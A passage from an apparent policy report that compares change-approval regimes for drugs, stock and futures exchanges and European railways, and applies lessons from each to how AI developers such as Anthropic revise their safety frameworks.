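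*Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019) sets out the procedure in detail. It was published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry bodies agree common technical rules. The company first writes a plan describing the change, its risks, the tests, the pass marks and the lighter route it wants to use. Once the regulator approves the plan, the company runs the tests and, if the product passes, reports the results by the agreed route. For example, one plan could cover a new stopper for several products that use the same container.

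Several conditions stop a company from using an old plan as a blank cheque:

- If a test result misses its pass mark, the company must use the ordinary route.
- If new information shows that the change is riskier than the plan assumed, the lighter route is no longer available.
- A plan cannot cover changes that add risk for patients or need new clinical data.
- If a plan covers several changes, the company has to consider their combined effect.

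The last condition resembles a proposal on small increases in risk that the nuclear regulator dropped after companies objected. Under ICH's rule for editing the plan itself, a company can usually replace a test by notifying the regulator if the new test is at least as good at detecting harm. A more significant edit may need prior approval or an entirely new plan. Without this rule, a company could get a strict plan approved and then quietly make its tests easier.

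A similar plan would shorten the wait for a developer that wants to replace an outdated biology exam. The developer and an AI safety institute could agree that any new exam must cover the same subjects, that the developer must run both exams on the same set of older models, and that the new danger score must flag every model the old score flagged. Replacing the exam would then need only a notice. Dropping the exam or raising the capability threshold would fall outside the plan and need full approval.

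This works for changes that somebody can test. Moving a decision from a board to an executive has no pass mark, so a plan could not cover it. The regulator also has to trust the company's internal controls. ICH warns that a factory may lose access to the lighter routes if its faults undermine how it manages changes.

Drug companies want such plans partly because they sell the same product in many countries, each with its own regulator. Getting even a simple manufacturing change approved worldwide may take more than five years, according to ISPE's *ICH Q12*, an article from a society of pharmaceutical engineers. AI developers would face the same difficulty if several governments each required prior approval for changes to one global framework.

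### Three types of change in the European Union

The European Union sorts changes to an approved medicine, which it calls variations, into three types. The European Medicines Agency's *New variations guidelines to streamline lifecycle management of medicines* (2025) gives an example of each. A company's change of address is Type IA, an agreed safety update is Type IB, and a new medical use is Type II.

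The European Commission's *Guidelines on the details of the various categories of variation* (2025) set out what happens to each:

- **Type IA:** The company makes the change first and notifies the authority within 12 months, or immediately for certain changes. The authority reviews the notice within 30 days, and the company must stop any change it rejects.
- **Type IB:** The company notifies the authority first. The authority has seven days to check whether the change belongs in this type and then 30 days to object. If it does not respond in those 30 days, the law treats the change as accepted.
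- **Type II:** The company waits for approval. The clock stops while it answers the authority's questions, and for a new medical use the authority may extend its review period to 90 days.

During the seven-day check, the authority can require the company to refile as Type II if the change may have a significant impact on quality, safety or effectiveness. Changes submitted together all follow the route of the highest type among them. This guards against the bundling that also worried the NRC.

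For changes that no list mentions, the Union switched the default from Type II to Type IB in 2010, according to AESGP's *Why is now the right time to modernise the EU variations system* (2020), a paper from a trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines. The share of Type II changes at the European Medicines Agency then fell and the share of Type IB rose, which the agency attributed to the new rules. The choice of default can therefore shift a lot of work between tiers. The AI screening questions also need a default for when the answer is "cannot tell". Sending those cases to a middle tier is reasonable if somebody checks the classification within a week, but much less so if nobody does.

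A company unsure how to classify a change can ask the authority before submitting it and should get a recommendation within 60 days. These recommendations help other companies only if they are added to the public list. AESGP complained in 2020 that the authorities had issued around 50 of them without updating the guidelines. The reformed rules require the agency to report new classifications to the Commission every year.

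### What the reform made lighter, and why

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1701* (2024) has applied since January 2025, and the new guidelines have applied since January 2026. The largest move to lighter tiers concerns biological medicines, which are made from living cells or organisms. Some manufacturing changes to these products used to count as Type II automatically, but regulators can now classify them by risk. Companies report most Type IA changes in one annual update, and a single notice can cover identical changes to several products. The reform also moved annual updates of coronavirus vaccines to the faster procedure already used for influenza vaccines, in which the agency gives an opinion within 55 days.

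The industry had argued that minor changes were taking up too much effort. According to AESGP, the average number of variations per approved medicine rose from 2 a year in 2010 to 3.5 in 2018. More than half of all submissions were minor. The European Medicines Agency received almost three times as many variations in 2018 as in 2008. AESGP also estimated that simpler reporting could save about 65 percent of the effort spent on Type IA changes.

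These figures need some caution. The numbers per medicine come from members of Medicines for Europe, an association of companies that wanted lighter rules, and AESGP itself linked the last big jump, in 2018, to Brexit and a new law against counterfeit medicines. Companies had asked for the light Type IA route, but according to the paper, total submissions rose after they got it, which fits the industry's case less well. AESGP thought the extra volume might make it harder for regulators to focus on important changes.

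The figures on volume measure workload, so they cannot show whether a lighter tier is safe. To judge safety, a regulator would want to know how often its reviewers had refused or corrected a particular kind of change, and how often companies had put a change in too low a tier. AESGP's statistics count submissions and measure neither. The Commission cited scientific advances and decades of manufacturing experience as reasons for relaxing the rules on biological medicines, but gave no figures.

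The French drug bulletin Prescrire asked the Commission to publish an assessment report on every Type II variation, which would have let outsiders see what problems the reviews were finding. The Commission published its final text barely two weeks after the consultation closed, and Prescrire says the Commission adopted none of its requests.

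## Stock and futures exchanges: filing changes to one's own rulebook

American stock and futures exchanges are a closer parallel to AI developers than nuclear operators or drug companies, which mostly ask permission to change a physical thing, such as a pump or a factory. The exchanges file changes to rulebooks they wrote themselves. These rulebooks cover which companies may list their shares, what kinds of order traders may place and what fees the exchange charges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews changes to the rulebooks of stock exchanges, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reviews changes to those of futures exchanges, where people trade contracts on the future price of things like wheat and oil.

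Exchanges also earn money under the rules they write. *The stock exchange rulemaking firehose* (Tierney, 2023) describes how member-owned exchanges became shareholder-owned companies, and cites an estimate that they earned $5.4 billion in fees in 2016. A fee schedule is part of the rulebook, so an exchange sets its prices through the same procedure it uses to regulate traders. An AI developer is in a similar position when it writes the conditions for releasing its own products.

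An exchange's rules mostly bind other people, so the exchange needs those rules to be legally valid. Tierney notes that an exchange may be unable to enforce a rule against its members if it was required to file the rule and did not. A safety framework binds the developer itself, which would lose nothing if a change that loosened the framework had no legal force because it was never filed. The equivalent penalty would keep the old text in force until the developer files the change, and someone outside the company would need the power to hold the developer to the old text.

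Under the SEC's Rule 19b-4, an exchange must file edits to its rules and also any stated policy, practice or interpretation that its existing rules do not "reasonably and fairly" imply. It therefore cannot avoid filing by keeping a rule's text and announcing a new reading of it. A similar rule for AI would require a filing from a developer that keeps its capability threshold but explains in a blog post that the threshold does not apply to its smaller models.

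### The SEC's ordinary route

Under Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act (*Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*), a stock exchange that wants to change its rules must file the change with the SEC, along with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC publishes the proposal, and anybody may comment. Within 45 days of publication, the SEC must approve the change, disapprove it or open proceedings to decide whether to disapprove it. It can take another 45 days if it publishes its reasons for needing longer or the exchange agrees. If it opens proceedings, it must tell the exchange what grounds for disapproval it is considering and offer a hearing. It must then decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension.

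The SEC must disapprove a change unless it finds the change consistent with the Securities Exchange Act, so the exchange has to show that it is. But if the SEC misses a deadline, the law treats the change as approved, so a poorly justified change can take effect because SEC staff did not review it in time.

The time limit normally runs from publication. If the exchange posts the proposal on its own website and the SEC does not send it for publication within 15 days, Section 19(b) starts the limit from the website date, so the SEC cannot delay a change by not publishing it.

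SEC staff can still reject a filing as deficient, in which case the SEC has not officially received it. Tierney quotes lawyers who say the agency commonly asks exchanges to clarify a proposal and resubmit it. The SEC's Inspector General examined 345 of the 3,494 proposed changes received in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, and found that staff had met the legal requirements but had not consistently recorded why they rejected filings. An AI regulator should have to record its reasons, because a request to resubmit can amount to a refusal that nobody outside the agency can check.

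### Rules that take effect on filing

An exchange can avoid the wait by designating a change as one of the following:

- an interpretation or policy about the meaning, administration or enforcement of an existing rule;
- a fee or other charge;
- a matter concerned solely with the exchange's own administration;
- another type of change that the SEC has specified by rule.

In 1994 the SEC used the last of these to create a category for "non-controversial" changes. Under *Filings with respect to proposed rule changes by self-regulatory organizations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, such a change must not significantly affect the protection of investors or the public interest, or significantly burden competition. It cannot come into operation for 30 days unless the SEC allows a shorter wait. The exchange must send the SEC the text and a brief description at least five business days before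 filing, which the SEC calls a "prefiling".

The SEC explained in 2008 that exchanges compete with trading venues that can change their rules without any review, so slow approval puts exchanges at a disadvantage. AI developers subject to approval would reasonably say the same about rivals in countries that don't require it, though this is a better argument for quick decisions than for no review.

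The weakness of this route is that the exchange chooses the category. The Boston Stock Exchange, for example, filed a new exemption from its options position limits, which cap how much of one kind of contract a trader may hold, as "non-controversial" (SEC, 2008). The exemption may well have been harmless, but it loosened a limit, and the exchange's label was enough to put it into effect on filing. A comparable change to an AI framework would get a yes on the screening question about lowering a safeguard.

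For 60 days after filing, the SEC can suspend a rule that took effect in this way if suspension appears necessary or appropriate in the public interest, to protect investors or to further the purposes of the Act. It does not have to show that the rule is unlawful. If it suspends the rule, it must open proceedings to approve or disapprove it. Under the SEC's *Delegation of Authority to the Director* (2010), the head of one division can order a suspension without a meeting of the commissioners. Anything done under the rule before the suspension remains valid.

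The power has been useful in disputes over prices. In May 2021 the SEC (2021) suspended fee changes by the exchanges in the New York Stock Exchange group, and later that year it suspended charges for a data feed on the options exchange MIAX. If the SEC does not suspend a fee, though, the people who pay it can do little. According to Tierney, courts will not review a decision not to suspend, and in 2020 an appeals court ruled out another way of challenging fees that apply to everyone.

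An AI version should bar the developer from releasing any model that depends on the new wording until the suspension period ends, because the developer cannot recall published files. Exchange rules filed as "non-controversial" already take effect before they come into operation, but the 30-day wait is shorter than the 60 days the SEC has to suspend them.

The SEC has also moved a category of changes to a stricter route. Its *Rescission of Effective-Upon-Filing Procedure for NMS Plan Fee Amendments* (2020) stopped fee changes under the plans that exchanges run jointly from taking effect immediately. The FDA, by contrast, can use guidance to move a type of drug change to a lighter route but not to a stricter one.

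### How many filings take the fast route

Tierney sorted about 24,000 notices on the rules of exchanges and similar bodies, published from 2000 to 2022, by outcome, based on their wording. Of these, 57.3 percent concerned changes with immediate effect, 19.9 percent were approvals and 3.2 percent were disapprovals. The SEC modified the proposal in another 12.3 percent.

These are shares of notices, and a change that needs approval usually produces at least two, the proposal and the decision, while one that takes effect on filing may produce only one. The share of changes that take effect immediately is therefore probably higher than 57.3 percent. The low rate of disapproval also understates the SEC's influence, because proposals that exchanges drop after an informal warning from staff do not appear in the published notices.

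Fee filings rose from 14 percent of stock exchange filings in 2000 to 39 percent in 2022. The rise began before Congress changed the law on fee filings in 2010, and exchanges were also selling more data and competing harder on price, so the increase does not by itself show that exchanges moved their business to the easiest route. It does show that one category can grow to make up a large part of what the regulator receives.

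Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for how often the SEC suspends a rule or the CFTC stays one. Without it, we can't tell whether suspensions are rare because exchanges classify their changes well or because agency staff miss the bad ones.

### The CFTC: certify, then wait ten business days

At the CFTC, an exchange can either ask for approval of a rule or certify for itself that the rule is lawful. If it asks, the eCFR's *Voluntary submission of rules for Commission review and approval* gives the agency 45 days, plus another 45 if the rule is novel, complex or economically important, or if the file is incomplete. If the CFTC does nothing in that time, the rule counts as approved. The agency must approve the rule unless it is inconsistent with the law, whereas the SEC can approve a rule only after finding that it is consistent with the law.

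The other route is self-certification. Under the eCFR's *Self-certification of rules*, the exchange sends the CFTC the rule at least 10 business days before implementing it and posts the same file on its website. The file contains the text with additions and deletions marked, an explanation of the rule's purpose and effect, and a certification that the rule complies with the law. The exchange must also describe any substantive objections it did not act on from board or committee members, its own members or traders, or state that there were none. AI developers could easily copy this requirement. If a company's safety staff had argued against raising a threshold, the regulator would learn of it from the filing rather than from a leak.

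The notice period used to be shorter. According to the CFTC, in 2008 a clearing house (which stands between the two sides of a trade) had to submit a rule only one business day ahead.

During the 10 business days, the CFTC can stay the rule for a further 90 days if it raises novel or complex issues, is inadequately explained, or may be inconsistent with the law. The public gets 30 days within that period to comment. The rule then takes effect unless the CFTC objects that it is unlawful. After an objection, the exchange can try again, but the objection is presumptive evidence that the exchange cannot truthfully certify the same rule. Section 19(b) has no such presumption for a rule the SEC has suspended.

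The CFTC can stop a rule that is already in use only while it pursues a case over a false certification or a petition to alter the rule, and the commissioners cannot delegate that decision to staff. Staff can order the earlier 90-day stay, so the CFTC has most of its practical power in those first 10 business days.

For some minor changes, an exchange need only send the CFTC a weekly list. These include corrections of typing errors, updated contact details and new grades of a commodity set by an independent third party, provided the third party did not create the grade solely for futures trading. These conditions address the concern, raised earlier about medicines, that a company might write the outside standard it then adopts. Other changes, such as those to holidays and dress codes, need no notice if the exchange keeps a record of them.

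The no-notice list also covers the administrative procedures of an exchange's board and committees, but not voting requirements, board composition, decision-making procedures or conflicts of interest. This distinction is similar to the one in the nuclear rule on quality assurance programmes.

Stricter routes apply where a mistake would do more damage. An exchange cannot self-certify changes to the important terms of certain farm contracts that traders already hold. The eCFR's *Special certification procedures for submission of rules* requires a clearing house important to the whole financial system to give 60 days' notice of changes that could materially affect risk. An AI regulator could likewise apply a stricter route to the few developers with the most capable models than to a smaller company making the same edit.

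### The dispute over event contracts

Event contracts pay out if a specified event happens, such as a party winning an election. Exchanges usually list them by certifying that the contracts comply with the law. The certification must reach the CFTC only one business day before trading starts, which is less notice than a new rule requires. Congress allows the agency to prohibit contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest.

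In 2023 the exchange Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC reviewed and prohibited them, and Kalshi sued. Kalshi argued that an election is not a game, so the contracts did not involve "gaming", and that businesses could use them to insure against changes in policy. The CFTC and other critics replied that staking money on an election is gambling, which many states prohibit. They also argued that few people would use the contracts as insurance and that the agency would end up policing elections.

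A federal court ruled for Kalshi in 2024 on the meaning of the statute's words. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, the court did not decide whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after a change of president, and in February 2026 withdrew a stricter rule it had proposed in 2024.

Exchanges have since listed contracts on sports results, and states have argued that these are gambling and fall under state law. In June, the CFTC proposed new rules in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The law firm Cahill (2026) explains that the rules would replace a flat ban on five kinds of event contract, and that the ban lacks the public-interest analysis the law appears to require. The CFTC had sent a final version to the White House by 23 November, according to *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House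 Review* (Jarvis, 2026).

The contracts could go ahead because the court preferred the exchange's reading of one undefined word to the CFTC's. The CFTC had the time and the power to object, but its objection depended on its own reading. A regulator that could stop only "material" weakenings of an AI framework would face the same risk if the rules didn't define that word.

### When silence counts as consent

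All the main routes at both agencies have the same default. If the regulator does nothing, the exchange gets its rule.

| Route | Time to act | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, ordinary | 45 to 90 days from publication, or up to 240 if it opens proceedings | Law treats the rule as approved |
| SEC, effective on filing | 60 days from filing to suspend | Rule stays in force |
| CFTC, voluntary approval | 45 to 90 days, or longer if the exchange agrees | Law treats the rule as approved |
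| CFTC, self-certification | 10 business days, plus 90 days after a stay | Rule takes effect |

This protects exchanges from a regulator that blocks proposals by not acting on them, whether from caution, hostility or neglect. It also saves work, because staff can let a harmless filing through without writing an approval and spend the time on a doubtful one.

A regulator's failure to object implies consent only if somebody there has read the filing. The SEC received 3,494 changes in two years, or about seven every working day. Free Writings' *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026) reports that event contract types at the CFTC rose from more than 220 in 2021 to over 8,000 in May 2026. Contract types are only a rough guide to the number of filings, but the CFTC's staff and leadership certainly did not grow at that rate. Mondaq's *Michael Selig Confirmed As CFTC Chairman* reports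 that the agency had a single Senate-confirmed official for the last few months of 2025.

Silence can also hide a deliberate choice. A regulator that approves a rule has to give reasons, which a court can find inadequate. In 2017 an appeals court faulted the SEC for approving a clearing house's plan largely on the clearing house's own account of its merits. When the review period runs out without a decision, no official has signed anything or given reasons. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff judged the change harmless, never opened the file or had instructions to leave it alone. Even a one-line statement that a named official had read the filing and did not object would tell them more. California's law on AI frameworks has no such review period, and a developer only has to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days.

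The number of filings should be less of a problem for AI. With a dozen published frameworks and perhaps a few revisions each year, a small team could read every one. A rewrite with a hundred changes would be harder, since only a specialist in biology or computer security could judge some of them in 10 business days. The CFTC's 90-day stay would help, but a novel change would still take effect if the experts had not finished by the end. It would be safer if, once the regulator had stayed a change for a stated reason, the old text remained in force until somebody approved the new one.

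## European railways: an independent assessor for significant changes

On European railways, a company that plans a significant change appoints an independent assessor to examine how it has handled the risks. The company then decides for itself what to do about the assessor's conclusions. The American regulators of reactors, medicines and exchanges instead have their own staff read the changes that companies send them.

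The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a "common safety method" for assessing risk. It has applied since May 2015 and replaced a similar 2009 regulation. The British rail regulator's guidance, the Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2018), lists new trains and a rebuilt station as technical changes and new operating rules as an operational change. The regulation also covers organisational changes that could affect operations or maintenance. The company making the change may be a train operator, the manager of the tracks and signals, a maintenance firm or, in some cases, a manufacturer.

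### The six criteria

The company first considers whether the change affects safety. If it does, the company decides "by expert judgement" whether the change is significant, unless the country has its own rule. The regulation lists six criteria without examples, so the examples below are invented.

| Criterion | What the company considers | A change that points towards "significant" |
|---|---|---|
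| Consequence of failure | The credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for protection elsewhere | New signalling software that could show a green light when another train is on the track ahead |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the industry or to this company | A small operator's first battery-powered trains, even if other operators have run them for years |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | Rebuilding a busy junction in stages, with four contractors, while trains keep running |
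| Monitoring | Whether staff can watch the change throughout its life and step in | Track fastenings sealed under concrete, where inspectors cannot see them |
| Reversibility | Whether the company can go back to the old system | Removing one of two tracks and selling the land |
| Sum of recent changes | Earlier safety-related changes to the same system that the company judged not significant | Moving a platform camera after two years of cuts to platform staff and longer trains |

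Under the first criterion, protection outside the changed system can make the worst case less severe. A faulty speedometer matters less if separate equipment brakes a train that is going too fast.

The last criterion addresses the problem of many small increases in risk. In the example, each change might be harmless, but together they could leave nobody able to see whether a passenger is caught in the last door. The earlier version, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009), required the company to add up changes to the same part of the system since the regulation came into force or since that part last went through the full risk process, whichever was later. Article 4 of the current regulation uses only the word "recent", which leaves the company to choose the period.

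The regulation does not specify how many criteria must indicate that a change is significant, or how to weigh them against each other. A railway company can find that a change is new and complicated and still conclude that it is not significant. It only has to keep enough documentation to justify the decision. Under the American nuclear rule, by contrast, a change must go to the regulator if the answer to any of eight questions is "yes".

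### What a significant change sets off

For a significant change, the company must follow a documented risk process. It describes the system and its boundaries, lists the reasonably foreseeable hazards, and shows that the risk from each is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has proved safe in use, or estimating the risk directly. Under the third method, if the failure of a technical function could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the regulation requires no further risk reduction once the company has shown that the failure will happen no more than once in a billion operating hours and has controlled design and software faults to a matching standard. The company also keeps a record of every hazard and who is responsible for controlling it.

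The company must appoint an assessor "at the earliest appropriate stage", unless other legislation already designates one. The assessor checks whether the company applied the process properly and whether the results are suitable, but may not dictate which of the three ways the company uses. The final report describes what the assessor checked, what fell outside the assessment, any breaches of the regulation and the assessor's recommendations.

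An assessor can be a firm, an individual, a department of the company itself or a national safety authority (the government body that supervises railways in each country). Every assessor needs expertise in risk management and in the relevant part of the railway, and must meet an international standard for inspection bodies, which covers independence. The two main ways to prove this are accreditation by a national accreditation body, which checks the competence of inspectors in many industries, and "recognition" by a ministry or safety authority. If nobody in another country will need to rely on the assessment, the national safety authority can agree to relax some requirements, but not those for competence, independence or impartiality.

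The official register listed 86 assessors in December 2018, 51 accredited and 35 recognised (Jovicic 2018, *Report on the Return of Experience (REX)*, an evaluation for the EU Agency for Railways, ERA). Accreditation bodies inspect one another through site visits. ERA tried to set up similar checks among the bodies that recognise assessors, but the one body that had volunteered for the trial withdrew. Latvia's only recognised assessor was part of the country's main railway company. An in-house assessor knows the railway well and can start early, but its staff's careers depend on the company whose work they judge.

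The assessor's opinion does not bind the company, which decides "if and how" to take the conclusions into account but must justify and document any disagreement. The company then signs a declaration that all the hazards it identified are under control, so it remains responsible even if the assessor approved everything. When a new train or a major part of the network needs official authorisation, the safety authority must accept this declaration. It can demand further checks or risk analyses only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

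The limits on the authority come partly from trade policy. According to the Office of Rail and Road, countries may have used safety requirements to keep out foreign competitors, so the European Union wanted an assessment made in one country to count in the others. Another assessor cannot reopen the conclusions if the system will run under the same conditions and meet equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. Shared acceptance would also spare AI developers the duplicate national reviews that drug companies face, but every country would then accept a poor assessment too.

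The railway arrangement fits none of the five routes for AI frameworks. The company must get an independent opinion before the change, which advance notice does not require. Unlike a refusal under prior approval, a negative opinion does not stop the change. The main pressure on the company is having to write down why it disagrees. The regulation does not require it to publish the report or its reply, so this pressure depends on an inspector asking for the file. It would be reasonable to require AI developers to publish both, with dangerous technical details removed.

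### Few changes count as significant

Jovicic found that companies declared only 2 to 5 percent of changes significant, and that most of these were technical. The share alone proves little, because a railway makes many small changes and a well-run system should let most of them through. It matters more how companies decide whether a change is significant.

Jovicic writes that companies "completely misused" the distinction, classifying almost everything as not significant to avoid the formal process and the assessor. He says many saw the assessor as a cost with no benefit, and some feared that an outsider would reveal internal problems, although assessors must keep what they learn confidential. Written justifications were usually very poor or missing. Some companies treated the duty to keep adequate documentation as permission to do nothing. People in the same company could classify the same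 change differently, depending on their previous experience.

Supervision did little to correct this. Some safety authorities told ERA that they did not check how companies applied the method, and some did not know how a company controlled the risks of a change it had called not significant. Companies have to summarise their decisions on significance in an annual safety report, but a summary doesn't show whether any particular decision was right.

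The same evaluation also supports a milder reading, that companies misclassified changes because they had too few experts and too little practice. European railways had traditionally worked by following detailed rules, and the method required them to think about risk instead. Jovicic estimated that no more than 10 to 15 percent of train operators, track managers and maintenance firms understood the method and applied it correctly. Qualified people were scarce, and in small companies the person responsible for risk assessment often had several operational jobs as well. Companies that understood the method had good experience with it, and ERA concluded that it worked and needed no urgent revision.

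Inexperience, the second explanation, fits the figures less well. The share of significant changes was 2 to 5 percent both in countries used to thinking about risk and in countries used to following rules. If inexperience were the main cause, the more experienced countries should have declared more changes significant. The figures are consistent with avoidance in both groups, but also with few changes being important.

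The evidence has other weaknesses. ERA sent its questionnaire to 115 safety authorities, certification bodies and assessors, and 38 replied. Twenty-one of them were assessors, who get more work when companies declare more changes significant. ERA did not survey the railway companies separately. When it presented the draft, though, some authorities and assessors said it was too favourable to the large companies. The most useful test would be for independent experts to reclassify a random sample of changes that companies had called not significant, but the evaluation includes no such test.

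The problem seems to have lasted. In *CSM Review vision document*, a paper for ERA on revising its safety methods, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) judged the earlier conclusions "still mostly applicable". By then the agency had issued more than 200 safety certificates and seen many companies' procedures for itself. Michiels and Spanhoff wrote that companies still concentrate on showing that a change is not significant, often because of the cost and time involved if it is.

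A company that honestly classes a change as not significant mainly avoids having to appoint an assessor. According to SaRS's *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), answers from webinars held by the Safety and Reliability Society, a company must identify and control the risks of every safety-related change, and must also appoint an assessor if the change is significant. Michiels and Spanhoff point out that showing a change is not significant already takes a proper risk assessment. A rule that required an outside auditor only for "material" revisions of an AI framework would give developers the same reason to find that their revisions were not material.

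Michiels and Spanhoff suggest involving the assessor periodically, for example once a year, instead of once for each significant change. The company would then pay for the assessor however it classified its changes, so it would gain much less from calling a change not significant. But a yearly assessment may come after a change has already been made. They also suggest a scoring matrix or clearer guidance on the six criteria, but advise against fixed numerical thresholds, which companies might misinterpret or apply where they do not fit.

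### When the assessor arrives too late

Even when a company declares a change significant, it often appoints the assessor at the end of the project, according to Jovicic. By then the design is frozen, and hardly any project allows late modifications, so the assessor can only agree or disagree with the company's reasons for leaving a fault in place. In some countries, companies commonly ignored the assessor's conclusions and didn't document their disagreement, although the regulation requires them to. Jovicic also describes backdated "cosmetic" paperwork, and large companies that limited what the assessor could examine but didn't want the report to make those limits clear.

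CER, an association of European railway companies, told ERA that assessors often report on whether the company followed the method correctly but write too little about the results, perhaps to avoid responsibility for them. It wants assessors to use their reports to judge the risks the company found and the measures it chose. An assessor of an AI framework could make the same mistake by confirming that the developer answered every screening question without checking whether the answers were right.

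ERA has tried to make assessors' work more uniform. Its web page on the regulation, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*, lists a standard template for the assessor's report and a recommendation on tracking unresolved problems. Assessors follow these recommendations under a voluntary agreement.

### Which criteria suit a written framework

Reversibility also works well as a test for changes to AI safety frameworks, as long as the reviewer asks whether the actions a revision allows, such as publishing a model's files, can be undone, rather than whether the wording can be changed back. Similarly, if a revision shortens how long a developer keeps records of suspicious requests, restoring the old period will not bring back records already deleted.

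The railway practice of considering recent changes together can also apply to AI safety frameworks, preferably with a fixed starting point, as in the 2009 regulation. Each proposed revision would come with a list of every change the developer had treated as minor since an outsider last examined the whole framework, and the reviewer would judge them together. The list would restart only after another full examination, so that a developer could not reset it by publishing a new version.

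The consequence of failure is much harder to estimate for AI, because developers have nothing like the railways' long record of accidents and component failures. A rough substitute is the worst outcome named in the part of the framework being revised, but this would put a harmless update to a biology test in the same class as the test's removal, because both concern the same catastrophe. The allowance for outside protection also needs care, since a developer might justify loosening one safeguard by pointing to another that it loosened last year.

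Monitoring overlaps with the screening questions on testing and on what outsiders can see, but it also affects how quickly someone would notice a mistake. A developer that changes a filter and keeps measuring how many dangerous requests get through may notice a problem within days, but dropping a test removes the measurement that would have shown the damage.

Novelty and complexity are less useful for choosing a route. Most methods for testing advanced AI are new, so sorting by novelty would put too many revisions in the highest class. Complexity is more useful for estimating how much time and how many specialists a reviewer needs.

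Unlike the AI screening questions, the six criteria also do not cover whether a change moves a decision to someone less independent, or whether it makes the system more or less safe. A much safer signalling system can therefore be significant because it is new and complicated. Companies had the most trouble with operational and organisational changes, and Jovicic reports that they did not know how to apply the criteria to such changes. ERA proposed that safety authorities examine these changes during ordinary supervision, whether or not the company called them significant. Revisions to an AI safety framework mostly concern who does what and when, so they resemble the changes that gave railway companies the most trouble.

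## Anthropic: every change goes to the board

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board of directors approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the management. The company then publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect and lists the differences in a changelog. The clause has no exception for small edits, so read literally it requires board approval even to correct a comma. A manager therefore gains nothing by calling a revision small, whereas a European railway company could avoid an assessor by calling a change insignificant.

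Anthropic announced much the same arrangement with the first version in 2023, in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, also approves decisions to develop or release models and decides what the policy means. The officer may therefore propose revisions that make their own job easier.

No outside body has to approve a change. Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. But a futures exchange that certifies its own rule has to post the text ten business days before using it.

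### What the Trust can stop

Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they hold no shares in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026 according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that, under the share structure Anthropic drew up for its stock market listing, the Trust elects and removes the directors who hold a majority of the authorised seats. The Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

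The board must consult the Trust on changes to the policy but can approve a revision that the trustees dislike. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, but that would be a drastic step over one paragraph and would probably come after the new text was in force. The policy sets no minimum time for the consultation and doesn't require the Trust to give a written opinion or the company to publish one, so a short phone call might satisfy the requirement.

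The Trust does have a veto elsewhere in the policy. It must approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers for Risk Reports, the assessments of its models' dangers that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The Trust and the board must also both approve any Risk Report in which the decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those that other developers already create. But the board can revise the whole policy after only consulting the Trust, so it could remove these vetoes against the Trust's wishes. Requiring the Trust's consent to any change in its powers would prevent this.

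### Five versions in 134 days

Anthropic has revised its policy faster than ever under this single strict tier, even though such a tier ought to cause needless escalation and delay. The first four versions came out over 20 months. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and four more versions followed by 8 July, at intervals of 27 to 43 days.

| Version | Effective | Anthropic's description | Main changes |
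|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | "minor updates" | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | "minor revision" | Excluded more insiders from the scope of a security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | "comprehensive rewrite" | Replaced the whole document |
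| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | "minor updates" | Redefined the AI research threshold; stated that the company may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No label | Gave the Trust powers over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | "minor" for terminology only | Rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon; changed the rules on reports about single models |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | "minor" for typos only | Redefined the AI research threshold again; made four changes to Risk Reports |

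The board may be quick because directors who know the company can read a short revision in an evening, which is an advantage over a regulator with a backlog. Or the directors may be approving what the executives send them without much scrutiny. The changelog lists only the changes that passed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has ever refused or altered one.

Version 3.4 shows how much can go through in one release. Besides the typos, it contained these five changes:

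- a narrower definition of the threshold for AI that automates AI research;
- access to fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with ordinary clearance had it;
- permission for a Risk Report to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication;
- a duty to disclose when the public version leaves something out;
- permission to divide a report among several external reviewers, provided that each part reaches at least one of them.

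The fourth change tightens the policy, although Anthropic notes that its previous report already met the new standard. The second loosens it in a way the five screening questions would miss, because the last one covers only what outsiders can see. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive for a growing workforce, and ordinary staff still get a version with few redactions. But the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides something important, and fewer employees can now do that. That last question should probably cover what staff can see as well.

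The policy does not require the board to vote on each change separately, so several can be bundled into one vote. Bundling cannot give a serious change a less strict approval process, since every change goes to the board, but it may lead directors and later readers to focus on the wrong change.

### A threshold under repeated revision

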